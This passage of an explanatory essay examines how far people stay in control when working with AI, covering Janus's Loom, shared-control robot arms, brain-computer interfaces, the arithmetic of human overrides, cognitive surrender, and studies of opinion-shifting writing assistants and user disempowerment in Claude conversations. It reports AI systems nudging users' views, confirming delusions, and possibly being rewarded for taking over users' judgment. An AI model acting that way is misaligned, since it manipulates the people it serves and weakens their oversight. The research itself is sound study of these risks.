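By this standard, it isn't enough for an AI to wait for instructions. The post also rejects "genies", which carry out orders, and "oracles", which answer questions, because to do either job well, an AI would need nearly all the same missing pieces it would need to be an agent. The bus official's assistant is partly a genie and partly an oracle.

### A session in Loom

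The post's main example of a suitable tool is Loom, which a researcher who writes as Janus built for GPT-3, an early base model. Janus had noticed that the first continuation was typically far worse than what the model could produce after many attempts. Loom generates several continuations at once and saves them as a tree, so the user can return to any point, edit the text or start a new branch. Janus usually generated at most a paragraph before choosing again, and read from a handful to more than a hundred continuations. The largest tree was about 10,000 pages long, and its longest branch was about 300.

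The bus official could use Loom to look for problems with the contract before they happen. A base model may not answer a direct question, so she begins a document that would contain the answer: "Report of the inquiry into the failure of the town's school buses. The first sign of trouble was". Loom shows her eight continuations. Three are about drivers quitting, two are about fuel prices and one is about a flooded depot. One repeats her sentence, and one turns into a ghost story. She opens a branch about the drivers and asks for eight more. After five rounds, she has a page explaining that the company paid its drivers only while children were on board, so they left for a parcel firm that paid for the whole shift. None of this happened, but it gives her a good reason to ask the four bidders whether they pay drivers for the whole shift.

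She wrote one sentence, but her choices determined much of what the page said. Choosing among eight continuations five times gives 8⁵, or 32,768, possible pages. If she had chosen the flooded depot, the page would have ended up being about insurance. Each choice was her judgment by the counterfactual test, provided she understood what she was choosing and why.

The model determined what she could choose from. She had never thought about unpaid hours, although she recognized the problem when she saw it. Perhaps one continuation in a hundred would have mentioned wheelchair lifts. The chance that at least one of *n* continuations raises a subject with probability *p* is

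1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With eight continuations, she has a 7.7 percent chance of seeing the wheelchair lifts mentioned. If she read a hundred, the chance would be 63 percent. For a subject that comes up once in 10,000 continuations, reading a hundred would give her only a 1 percent chance of seeing it. She could type "wheelchair lifts" herself, but only if she had already thought of them.

A model's habits can also shape the result without any goal behind them. If three quarters of the continuations at every step blame the company rather than the town, and the official picks whichever is best written, she will usually end up blaming the company. The paragraphs she keeps then make similar ones more likely. The post compares prompting a base model to rolling a ball over an uneven surface, where the surface determines the ball's path between pushes. One reader made a related point about prejudice in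 reply to the post's claim that safety researchers, unlike companies, need not worry about embarrassing output. The reader said that a model inclined to write "Men are doctors; women are nurses" has something wrong with its picture of the world, whoever is using it.

Still, a habit is easier to deal with than a goal. Once the official notices that the town never gets the blame, she can write a sentence blaming it, and the model will continue from there. A system with the goal of making the company lose might steer the text back toward that outcome.

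The invention of Loom shows how hard it can be to divide the credit between a person and an AI. In 2020 Janus was playing AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on GPT-3, through a homemade interface that showed up to a dozen continuations. Janus already wanted a way to save branches in a tree. During a fight scene, a character began to describe a "Loom of Time". Janus influenced another character to ask about it, and a later branch contained an operating manual with ideas for the interface. Janus was sure that this could not have happened without all the earlier selecting, and felt that the manual put into words something already in their mind. But Janus had not chosen or expected a manual, and much of the first description of Loom came from the model, even though the need and the selection were Janus's.

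This testimony comes from an unusually devoted user, who sometimes spent hours a day with the model. Janus also says that GPT-3 had helped with safety research mostly indirectly, such as by giving a better sense of how language models behave. The post concedes that much of the evidence for its approach is anecdotal.

### What readers objected to

One reader considered the most fundamental objection to be that nobody knows how to tell whether a person retains control over the cyborg they have become part of. The reply was that this question is critical, because the whole point is to find systems in which the person stays fully in control. The post acknowledges that its intuitions about agency are not formalized or well understood. It describes a significant risk of building a system in which the person is not the source of agency, and a wish to avoid relying entirely on the good judgment of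 the researchers involved. That caution is sensible, because someone whose judgment the model had gradually shifted would be poorly placed to notice the change.

In the discussion that followed, one person listed the possible results as the human in control, the machine in control, or something in between. Another thought a failure would look more like new goals emerging that neither the human nor the machine had at first than like a power struggle.

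A sympathetic reader found the claim about steering important but false if stated without conditions, and asked about characters in the generated text that seem to pursue goals. A base model may have no goals, but it can continue a story about a schemer, and the schemer's lines will follow a plan. If the official's imaginary inquiry quotes a company lawyer, the lawyer may argue skillfully for the company. The official can cut the lawyer out, but she may not want to if the argument convinces her.

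Other users described losing track of the boundary between their own thoughts and the generated text. One felt no barrier at all, much as a player stops noticing the game controller, and warned that this left them open to being hurt by what the characters said. Janus had experienced this too and had designed interfaces to encourage it, believing that a good interface is invisible. But Janus found that seeing many continuations side by side weakened the effect, because it showed how arbitrary each one was. This side-by-side view may be Loom's most useful feature for keeping track of whose idea is whose.

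Several readers worried about speed. If an AI can do a share *p* of the work in no time at all, and a person has to do the rest, the work as a whole can speed up by at most

S = 1 / (1 − p)

which is a factor of 2 when the AI does half and 10 when it does nine tenths. One skeptic would have been very surprised if cyborgism raised the pace of research by even 50 percent, and expected agents to win. A reply conceded that AI working alone would eventually outcompete AI that people steer, but held that nobody knew how far the second kind could go. The formula leaves little room for comfort. Anyone who wants to go more than ten times faster has to cut the human part below a tenth, and in cyborgism the human part is the steering.

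The authors had raised the same difficulty in another form, arguing that usefulness and agency are not independent. They give the example of a missile. Its designer can improve its shape and aim but cannot predict the wind, so the next big improvement is a computer that steers the missile in flight. They also expect people to be tempted to collect data on the human's choices and automate them. Loom would be well suited to this, because each time the official picks one of eight continuations, she produces an example from which a model could learn to pick for her.

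### When the model has been trained to reach goals

By late 2026, the leading models have developed in the direction the post warned against. Companies train them with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever scored well. People increasingly use them as agents that work through long tasks by themselves. The post had already contrasted ChatGPT with its base model, describing ChatGPT as a limited character that actively tries to answer questions, and in much the same way each time. According to the post, working with an agent lets a second set of preferences, which people can rarely see, affect the thinking. By the post's definition, then, someone who works with a current assistant is not the only one steering.

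Loom also gives its user less control over such a model. Janus almost always used base models because steering by selection depends on having varied continuations. If all eight continuations recommend the second-cheapest company in different words, the official can choose only how the recommendation is worded.

An agent also makes many choices before its user sees anything. In Loom, she chose after every paragraph. An agent that compares the bids for her might take 200 steps, opening files, making searches and dropping lines of inquiry, and then show her a report. She could tell it to stop and ask after each step, but that would again limit the work to her speed.

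This doesn't mean that the agent steers against her. Training may make it better at pursuing exactly what she asked for, which would make her like Ashby's controller. But her control would then depend on the agent's goals matching hers, a dependence that cyborgism was meant to avoid. If she has access to a base model, she can still use it to imagine what might go wrong with a contract, but few people would use one to check 200 pages of bids when an agent does it far better. So it seems possible to remain very nearly the only one steering, but mainly in open-ended work where a few good ideas matter more than reliability. The approach is in trouble as a way to keep humans in charge of the most capable systems. "Cyborgism" never promised that it would last, and its aim, like Licklider's, was to make good use of an interim period.

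### Would a faster connection keep people relevant?

Perhaps people could keep steering faster systems if they could communicate with them faster. Engelbart started by observing that people act on the world only through "limited motor channels", and Licklider called people "noisy, narrow-band devices". The core aim of *Cyborgism* is to reduce this limit. It suggests showing users how strongly the model favored each word, training models on one person's data to fit that person's thinking, and eventually adding eye tracking and recordings of brain activity. It warns that the later proposals are extremely speculative. The argument is that an AI will take more steps, and faster ones, than anyone can direct by typing, so a wider channel would let people direct more of them.

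A faster connection out of the brain helps people who know what they want sooner than they can express it. When the official picks one continuation out of eight, she conveys 3 bits with a click that takes perhaps a second. Reading the eight continuations, at 60 words each and 240 words a minute, takes her two minutes. A device that read the choice straight from her brain would save her only the second. Similarly, Licklider's record of his working hours shows that he spent hours getting measurements into a usable form, and he would have gained nothing from announcing his conclusion faster. For someone making a difficult decision, better displays would probably do more, because they make reading and comparing easier.

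People with paralysis are often in the opposite position. They may know at once which cup they want but be unable to reach for it. Researchers develop brain-computer interfaces for them, which turn brain activity into commands for a machine. These commands are often so unclear that researchers have an AI help carry them out, and in these experiments they can see quite precisely what the person still decides.

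### Sharing the controls of a robot arm

The simplest form of shared control adds the person's command to the AI's:

u = (1 − α) · u_person + α · u_AI

Here *u* is the machine's movement, and α is the AI's share, from 0 (the person does everything) to 1 (the AI does everything). In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) used this formula to set the direction of a robot arm that people guided with a joystick. If the person pushes straight ahead and the AI pushes equally hard toward a can 60 degrees to the right, the arm moves 14 degrees to the right at α = 0.25, 30 degrees at 0.5 and 46 degrees at 0.75.

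The share looks like a measure of who is in control, but it is a misleading one. Suppose the AI has picked the wrong can, and the person pushes directly away from it. If we count movement toward that can as positive, the person pushes with −1 and the AI with +1, so

u = −(1 − α) + α = 2α − 1

At α = 0.4 this is negative, and the arm moves away from the wrong can, as the person wants. At α = 0.6 it is positive, and the arm keeps approaching that can. Pushing sideways won't help for long, because the AI recalculates its direction from wherever the arm is. With equal pushes and any α above one half, the arm gets closer to the AI's goal at every moment, so at 0.6 the person supplies 40 percent of each command but has no control over where the arm ends up.

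In Collier and colleagues' setup, people could still stop the arm by letting go of the joystick, because it moved only while they were using it. When the person and the AI aim for the same can and push in the same direction, α doesn't affect the path. According to Collier and colleagues, many systems raise α as the AI becomes more confident about the person's goal. This works well when the AI is right, but when it is confidently wrong, the person's corrections have the least effect when they are most needed.

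### Brain interfaces with an AI copilot

In UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), four people wore a cap that recorded the brain's electrical activity through the scalp (EEG). Three had no motor impairment, and one was paralyzed from the waist down. One program decoded the recordings into intended movements, and a second, the copilot, used a camera and helped with the task. The participants moved a cursor to eight targets, holding it on each for at least half a second, and used a robotic arm to move four blocks to marked positions.

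Everyone was significantly faster with the copilot. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a review of the field, reports that the healthy participants hit targets at 2.1 times their unaided rate and the paralyzed participant at 3.9 times. He could not do the block task without the copilot, but with it he finished in about six and a half minutes. The review reports his success rate as 93 percent.

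A co-author quoted in the University of Illinois' *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis* explains that the copilot inferred what the person intended from the surroundings, the nature of the task, the earlier commands and the latest decoded signal. In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer who was not involved, says this can work because someone's movements are fairly predictable once their goal is known. The person has to convey which block to move, and the AI can work out most of how to move it.

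Fernández thinks the copilot helps without taking control away from the user. That seems fair for the choice of block, as long as the copilot infers it correctly. But the researchers told the participants what to do, so the results show how well people reached goals that somebody else set. The review lists unknown targets and changing conditions among the problems for future research. At home, a person may change their mind halfway to the cup, or want something the copilot has never seen anyone want. Fernández also points out that only one patient took part, there was no control group, and the tasks did not imitate daily life.

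*Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that varied what was left to the user. Thirty healthy people, working in pairs, used robots to serve themselves food and drink in a simulated kitchen. An eye tracker followed their gaze. They chose between two options by imagining a movement, which an EEG decoder tried to recognize, and could cancel a choice by clenching their jaw. Each pair tried three levels of automation. A trial succeeded if both people had the right items in front of them within ten minutes.

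| Level | What the user decided | Successful trials | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted teleoperation | The route, the object and the action | 2 of 15 | 8 minutes |
| Shared autonomy | The destination, the object and the action | 12 of 15 | 7 minutes |
| Full automation | The food and the drink | 10 of 15 | 2.5 minutes |

Letting the robots handle the driving made a very large difference. Letting them handle everything except the choice of food saved more time, though the difference in success between the last two levels of automation could easily be chance. No trial ran out of time under full automation, so all five failures must have involved serving a wrong item. The robots decided very little of importance, but people still got the wrong food because the one decision people still made passed through the EEG decoder.

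In tests the decoder was right 59 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. If errors are equally likely in both directions and both options are equally common, each reading carries

1 + 0.59 × log₂ 0.59 + 0.41 × log₂ 0.41 ≈ 0.02 bits

out of a possible 1. By the same calculation, the jaw clench, which the system recognized 96 percent of the time, carries about 0.76 bits. The live system waited for three matching readings before it acted, and some people's signals were much clearer than others', so the figure for EEG is only a rough average. But it shows how far this kind of brain recording is from giving anyone a wide channel to an AI. With shared autonomy, people first picked the object by looking at it, which kept a misread brain signal from bringing them a different meal. Douglas and colleagues note that full automation might have done better if it had used the eye tracker too.

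### The feeling of being in control

Collier and colleagues also asked 24 people how much control they felt while they guided the arm toward a small can. The participants did not know α, the AI's share of control, which ranged from 0 to 1. The higher α was, the less they agreed with statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm." The arm took shorter paths when α was higher, so people tended to feel more in control when the arm performed worse. The correlation between felt control and path length was 0.52. At some high values of α, though, the arm took a nearly ideal path and people still rated their control above neutral.

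In the study's second part, participants set α themselves with a dial. The average α was at or close to 0.5, the dial's starting position, in just over half of the 192 trials. In two thirds of the trials, nobody touched the dial after the task began. The researchers acknowledge that the starting position may have influenced people and that using the dial while steering may have been too much effort. Either way, whoever chose the starting position had a good deal of influence over how much control participants kept.

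The kitchen experiment gives weaker evidence. Positive feelings of agency differed somewhat across the three levels, but no two levels differed significantly from each other, and feelings of helplessness did not differ. Most people preferred full automation because it was less work, but people who depend on a robot every day might not. In an earlier three-week study described by Collier and colleagues, people with spinal cord injuries were more satisfied on average with operating a robot manually than with full automation, although manual operation took much more effort.

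How much control people feel they have can also differ from how much they actually have. According to a common theory in psychology, the feeling depends on a comparison between what people expect to happen when they act and what does happen. Collier and colleagues therefore suggest estimating the feeling from the angle between the person's command and the arm's movement, which is easy to calculate while the arm is moving. A large angle would be a useful warning, but a small one could mean either that the person is directing the arm or that the AI's command happened to match theirs. Collier and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people took credit for improvements that came from automatic assistance they knew about.

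Someone who pushes a joystick has formed an intention that researchers can compare with the result. Someone writing with an AI often hasn't. One reader of *Cyborgism* reported feeling "most completely myself" when their thoughts and an AI's were intertwined, and there is no reason to doubt the feeling. But if the assistant finishes the official's sentence before she has decided how it should end, there is no earlier intention to compare the ending with. She may still read it, find that it is just what she meant, and feel entirely in control.

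## Who decides when the AI supplies the options or the answer?

The official can still delete the assistant's ending to her sentence, however it got there. Many offices rely on this kind of final say, in which a person can accept or replace the AI's proposed answer. Whether this improves the result depends on which answers the person replaces, and it becomes harder for the person to help as the AI gets better.

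### The arithmetic of overriding

Suppose a share *p* of the assistant's answers are right. The official replaces a share *a* of the right answers with wrong ones, and a share *b* of the wrong answers with right ones. Together they are right at a rate of

p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

The assistant alone is right at a rate of *p*. The pair beats it if she corrects more errors than she adds, so that (1 − p)b is greater than pa. Dividing by 1 − p gives

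b > a × p / (1 − p)

An AI that is 85 percent accurate gives about 5.7 right answers for every wrong one (0.85/0.15). An official who changes 5 percent of the right answers to wrong ones must therefore correct more than 28 percent of the wrong answers to improve overall accuracy. At 99 percent accuracy, there are 99 right answers for every wrong one, so the same official would have to correct 495 percent of the wrong answers to break even, which is impossible.

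| Assistant's accuracy | Wrong answers in 1,000 | *b* must exceed | Largest *a* that even a perfect error-catcher can afford |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 300 | 2.3*a* | 43% |
| 85% | 150 | 5.7*a* | 18% |
| 95% | 50 | 19*a* | 5.3% |
| 99% | 10 | 99*a* | 1.0% |

The requirement grows so fast because wrong answers become scarce. At 99 percent accuracy, 1,000 answers contain ten errors. Even if the official fixes all ten, she cancels the gain if she wrongly changes ten of the other 990. So a person whose final say helped last year may do harm this year, even if she is just as good at the job, because the office has bought a better model. Her *b* may also fall, since the remaining errors are probably harder to spot.

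The formula counts all errors as equally bad, which they often aren't. If a missed error costs *C* and a needless override costs *c*, the condition becomes

b > a × p / (1 − p) × c / C

Suppose that sending a full bus over the weak bridge is as bad as 1,000 needless detours, and that 99 percent of the AI's routes are safe. The official's veto then does more good than harm if the share of dangerous routes she blocks is more than about a tenth of the share of safe routes she blocks. If she blocks one safe route in ten, for example, she only has to stop more than about 1 percent of the dangerous ones. A veto can therefore be worth keeping long after the person has stopped improving the average answer.

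### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 percent of the systems studied, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a measure of how much individual results vary. But they did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than whichever performed better alone, the person or the AI.

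Vaccaro and colleagues discuss one set of experiments that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was 73 percent accurate on each of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and classifying photographs of birds. People spotting fake reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. People classifying birds were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 63 percent of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI on it. Across all the experiments they discuss, the pair did 0.46 better than the human alone when the human was the better member, and 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was.

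Most of those systems were older than today's chatbots, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappears if one counts only the studies from 2022 and 2023. The loss has since returned in newer research on generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and read this research, and the agents repeat the search as more papers appear. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse by 0.35 than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone.

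Only 171 of the results include a test of the AI alone, so the second figure rests on a small and perhaps unusual part of the literature. Results also varied widely between experiments. The AI agents may have misread some papers. A model from another family did the larger audit, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that different families may make similar mistakes. The comparison is also demanding, because it measures the pair against whichever of the person or the AI turned out to be better. An office has to guess that beforehand, so a pair that does slightly worse than the better one may be a reasonable hedge. Still, two analyses of almost entirely different studies found results in the same direction. In the newer one, combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, though this is only a correlation.

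*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reports a much more encouraging result. The study analyzed 11,008 answers from 667 people to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People first worked alone and were right 55.5 percent of the time. They then worked in conversation with one of two models, GPT-4o, which scored 71 percent alone, or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 39 percent. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16. People with GPT-4o also did better than GPT-4o alone. With GPT-4o, people switched from a wrong answer to a right one on 29 percent of questions and from a right answer to a wrong one on 8.6 percent. With Llama, the figures were 25 and 12.3 percent.

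People improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they cannot simply have been copying its answers. The overriding arithmetic assumes that the AI gives a finished answer, which the person accepts or rejects. In a conversation, a person can use a definition or a partly correct argument from the AI to reach an answer that neither had at the start. For comparison, Riedl and Weidmann applied their method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people saw the AI's recommendation and an explanation but could not reply. In that experiment, people with AI did worse than people alone on every question that the AI got wrong.

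Both models are old now, and a person can add far more to a model that scores 71 percent than to one that scores 99 percent. The people who did best alone did not always do best with AI. Skill at inferring what information the AI had predicted success in the conversations but did not help people working alone.

People's answers can also be pooled with the AI's. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than either medical professionals or AI systems, because the two made systematically different errors that partly canceled out. Each doctor's answer is only one of several in the pool, so people improve the accuracy without any of them needing to have the final say.

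### Cognitive surrender

People who have the final say also have to use it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how readily people do so in three experiments. They gave 1,372 participants puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball seems to cost 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could ask a chatbot for help and then type any answer they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each with a short, confident explanation.

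In the first experiment, people consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7 percent of its right answers and 79.8 percent of its wrong ones. People solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles without a chatbot. With one available, they solved 71.0 percent of those on which it was right and 31.5 percent of those on which it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender, meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves.

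The 79.8 percent figure overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were ones that tempt people even without it, so someone who had already thought of 10 cents and asked the chatbot to confirm it would count as having surrendered. The fall from 45.8 to 31.5 percent, or about one puzzle in seven, is a better measure of the damage. The researchers also recorded whether people followed an answer but not how hard they had thought first, so a participant who studied the explanation and found it convincing counts the same as one who never read it.

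The effect on confidence is harder to explain away. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall significantly when they happened to get more wrong answers from it.

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and found out immediately whether they had been right. They overrode 42.3 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 percent in the control group. They also followed more of its right answers, 92.2 percent compared with 87.6 percent, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. They still followed well over half of the wrong answers. Because they received both the money and the feedback, the experiment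 cannot show which helped. The bus official gets no payment for each correct decision and no immediate feedback, and she may learn that she chose badly only when the buses don't come in January.

These figures can go into the overriding formula. Some overrides only replaced one wrong answer with another, and the paid participants correctly overrode 37.1 percent of the wrong answers. They rejected 7.8 percent of the right ones. Dividing 37.1 by 7.8 gives about 4.8, which means that people who behaved like this would improve on an AI only if its accuracy was below about 83 percent. The chatbot's was about 50 percent, so they improved on it easily. Reviewing an assistant that is right 99 percent of the time, they would bring the result down to

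0.99 × 0.922 + 0.01 × 0.371 ≈ 0.916

or 91.6 percent. Real reviewers would probably override such an assistant less often once they noticed how good it was. That would protect the right answers, but more of the rare wrong ones would get through.

People who form an opinion before seeing an AI's answer can still be swayed by it. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which people looked at 12 faces and said whether they were mostly sad or mostly happy, then saw the response of an AI that the researchers had made biased. They changed their answer on 32.7 percent of the trials where the AI disagreed and 0.3 percent of those where it agreed. Working with the biased AI also made people's own judgments more biased.

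### Writing assistants that shift opinions

An AI can affect a decision without recommending anything. Several experiments with writing assistants have measured this influence by comparing groups of people.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users’ Views*, asked people to write about whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them an AI assistant that suggested continuations biased towards one side of the question. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that the experiment had more than 1,500 participants and that those with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it. They were also significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

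*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two later experiments with 2,582 people, who wrote about questions such as whether felons should be allowed to vote. Although they had complete control over the text, their attitudes in a survey after the task had moved toward the assistant's position. According to Science News Explores' *Sneaky*, this happened even to people who had used none of the suggestions, and three quarters of the participants considered the suggestions reasonable and balanced. Scientific American reports that warning people before or after they wrote did not help.

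To find out how this happens, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (*Reactive Writers*, 2026) played 19 people a recording of their own writing session and asked what they had been thinking. The team also analyzed the logs of 1,291 sessions. Suggestions appeared when a writer paused for about two seconds, which is often when someone is searching for an idea. Writers then stopped searching and considered whether they agreed with the suggestion, and if they did, they built on it. Seeing suggestions on a topic strongly predicted that the topic would appear in the essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. The writers felt fully in control because they could always edit the result.

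The official might pause after typing "The most important consideration is" and see the suggestion "punctuality". She agrees that punctuality is important, but she may have stopped asking what is most important, which is the question she set out to answer.

Researchers deliberately biased the assistants in these experiments, and a shift in a survey taken right after writing may not last. An ordinary assistant could influence users less, or influence different users in different directions. But Bhat and colleagues point out that any assistant must include some arguments and omit others. If many officials use the same assistant, even a weak influence could shift many contracts in the same direction.

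People also often leave AI text unchanged when asked to edit it. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with political proposals from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. For each proposal, an AI then wrote its own paragraph using only the person's rating, reasons or paragraph. The researchers asked people to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion. They edited 23 percent of the paragraphs, mostly very slightly. The rate stayed below 30 percent for every kind of input, even when the AI received only the rating and had to supply all the reasons itself. The AI may have guessed well, or people may not have thought the differences were worth the effort of editing. Either way, a reader who relied on the paragraph to learn why the person held the opinion could easily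 be wrong.

In an organization, the person with the final say may be several steps from the original analysis. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, describes how assumptions and doubts can disappear along the way. Suppose the colleague who pays the invoices writes that one company will be cheapest if the price of diesel doesn't rise by more than a tenth. The assistant's summary calls it "probably the cheapest", and the slide for the town council says "cheapest". Nobody has made an obvious mistake, but the council no longer has any reason to ask about diesel, so *b* has fallen to zero for that error. Hill's account is a theory without data of its own. People were dropping conditions from summaries long before AI, but AI produces more summaries, faster, and they look complete.

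Gutoreva and colleagues argue that AI influences attention before conscious deliberation begins, at a level that conventional oversight cannot reach. The writing experiments support the claim about attention, but the claim about oversight goes too far, because the researchers found the influence by comparing groups. The participants could not make that comparison because each saw only one version.

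### Disempowerment in real conversations

Experiments show how an assistant can affect people's judgment, but not how often it does. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. In their example, someone must decide whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might lead that person to believe the forest is scrubland, or pressure them into ranking jobs above wildlife when those aren't their real priorities. It might also draft a public comment that misstates their view, and they might send it because they are short of time.

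A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the study mostly measures the potential for disempowerment. A case is severe for beliefs when the AI confirms a delusion or makes up information, for values when the person systematically hands moral judgments to the AI, and for actions when the person hands over many decisions in different areas of life. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

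Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common of the three severe kinds, appearing in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Signs that someone had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048 percent, and signs that someone had acted against their own values in 0.018 percent. Some users sent a partner or relative a message the AI had written, then came back to say things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgments, though such judgments would be hard to recognize within a single conversation.

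Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 percent of those about health, and less than 1 percent of those about software, which made up roughly 40 percent of all use. Low rates can still involve many people, since 0.076 percent of 100 million conversations a day is 76,000 conversations.

These figures are less precise than they look. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, that counts a moderate rating and a severe one as agreement. The model also flagged some conversations because the user seemed to treat the AI as a master, when the AI had to call the user "Master". The study covers one company's product, and two of its authors worked for that company. Because it assesses each conversation separately, it misses anyone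 who later regretted a decision but never told Claude, so its rates of actual harm are probably too low.

The bus official would hardly appear in these statistics. She asked for help with a work document, and the assistant turned "reliable" into "few late arrivals". On the study's scale, hers would be at most a mild case, in which the AI may subtly influence a user who keeps authority. The study is therefore evidence about people who hand over judgment openly and often, and provides little evidence about the small, unnoticed shifts seen in the writing experiments, which could be far more common.

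The researchers also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received more approval than average. Approval was also above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief, but below average when they had acted against their values, perhaps because many had noticed and regretted it. If developers train models on such ratings, they could reward the models for taking over people's judgment. However, the researchers found that selecting responses with a model Anthropic trains to predict people's preferences did not much change how common disempowering responses were. The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, and the researchers could not establish why. The models had changed, but the users who gave ratings and what they were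 willing to confide may have changed too.

### When deferring is good judgment

Sharma and colleagues do not consider deference disempowering in itself. A patient who follows a doctor's advice, for example, may be acting entirely on her own values. Shaw and Nave likewise accept that deferring to a statistically superior system can be the best choice.

Suppose the official and the assistant each answer a yes-or-no question. She is right with probability *h* and it is right with probability *p*, their errors are independent, and she has nothing else to go on. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the official is

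h(1 − p) / [h(1 − p) + p(1 − h)]

If she is right 90 percent of the time and the assistant 85 percent, she is right in 61 percent of their disagreements and should trust herself. If the assistant is right 99 percent of the time, that figure falls to 8 percent, and she should usually defer to it, even though she is just as good at her job. Feeling sure doesn't change this unless she tends to feel surer when she is right. Hill likewise argues that executives' confidence alone does not justify rejecting an accurate recommendation.

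An official who always defers to the assistant seems to fail the counterfactual test, since her own view of a case would not have changed the result. But her decision to rely on the assistant can pass it. If she checked its record and would have stopped using it had the record been poor, then relying on it is her own judgment, made on grounds she understands. Her control is coarser, though, because she decides whether the town uses the assistant to calculate fines and no longer decides whether a particular company pays one.

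This defense needs a track record. To be 95 percent sure that an assistant is wrong less than 1 percent of the time, someone has to check about 300 similar cases and find no errors, because an assistant with a 1 percent error rate would get through 300 cases without a mistake only about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). An office that handles a few late buses every day could collect 300 cases within months. If it awards four contracts a year, collecting 300 contract cases would take 75 years, and the company behind the assistant will have replaced the model many times by then. For contracts, the official can know that the assistant did well on other people's tests, but that is a weaker reason to defer to it.

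The record also describes an average case, and she may know that this one is different. Perhaps a depot manager has told her that one bidder's mechanics are about to leave. The sensible first step is to give the assistant that information. If its answer still doesn't take the information into account, she has a good reason to override it, even if the assistant is right 99 percent of the time. Suppose she overrides five answers in 1,000, each time because she has a fact that the assistant lacks, and she corrects four errors and spoils one right answer. The pair then gets 993 right instead of 990. Overriding a very accurate assistant can still help, but the overrides have to be rare and the reasons for them specific.

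An assistant has no track record on questions whose answers nobody can score. It may predict fuel costs with 99 percent accuracy, but no such figure exists for its advice on how much a town should pay to give disabled pupils a shorter ride. The official can take that advice as she might take a thoughtful friend's, and it may change her mind. If she adopts the assistant's weighting because it is usually right about fuel, she is relying on an irrelevant record and handing over part of the governance of the task along with its execution.

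Even when an AI has an excellent record, people may have reasons to keep making a decision themselves, though they would do it slightly worse. If people had the final say over an assistant that is right 99 percent of the time, and behaved like Shaw and Nave's paid participants, they would get about seven fewer answers right in every hundred than the assistant alone. Few towns would accept that loss to have a person work out the fines for late buses, but they might accept a similar loss to have elected councilors decide which school to close, because residents can question the councilors and vote them out.

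## What happens to people's own competence, and do they notice?

Councilors who keep the power to decide which school to close must also stay able to make that decision. Likewise, an official who has the final say over an AI assistant's work must stay able to judge it. If the assistant does nearly all the work, she gets little practice, and as long as the results stay good, she gets no sign of whether she could still manage alone.

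### Bainbridge's ironies

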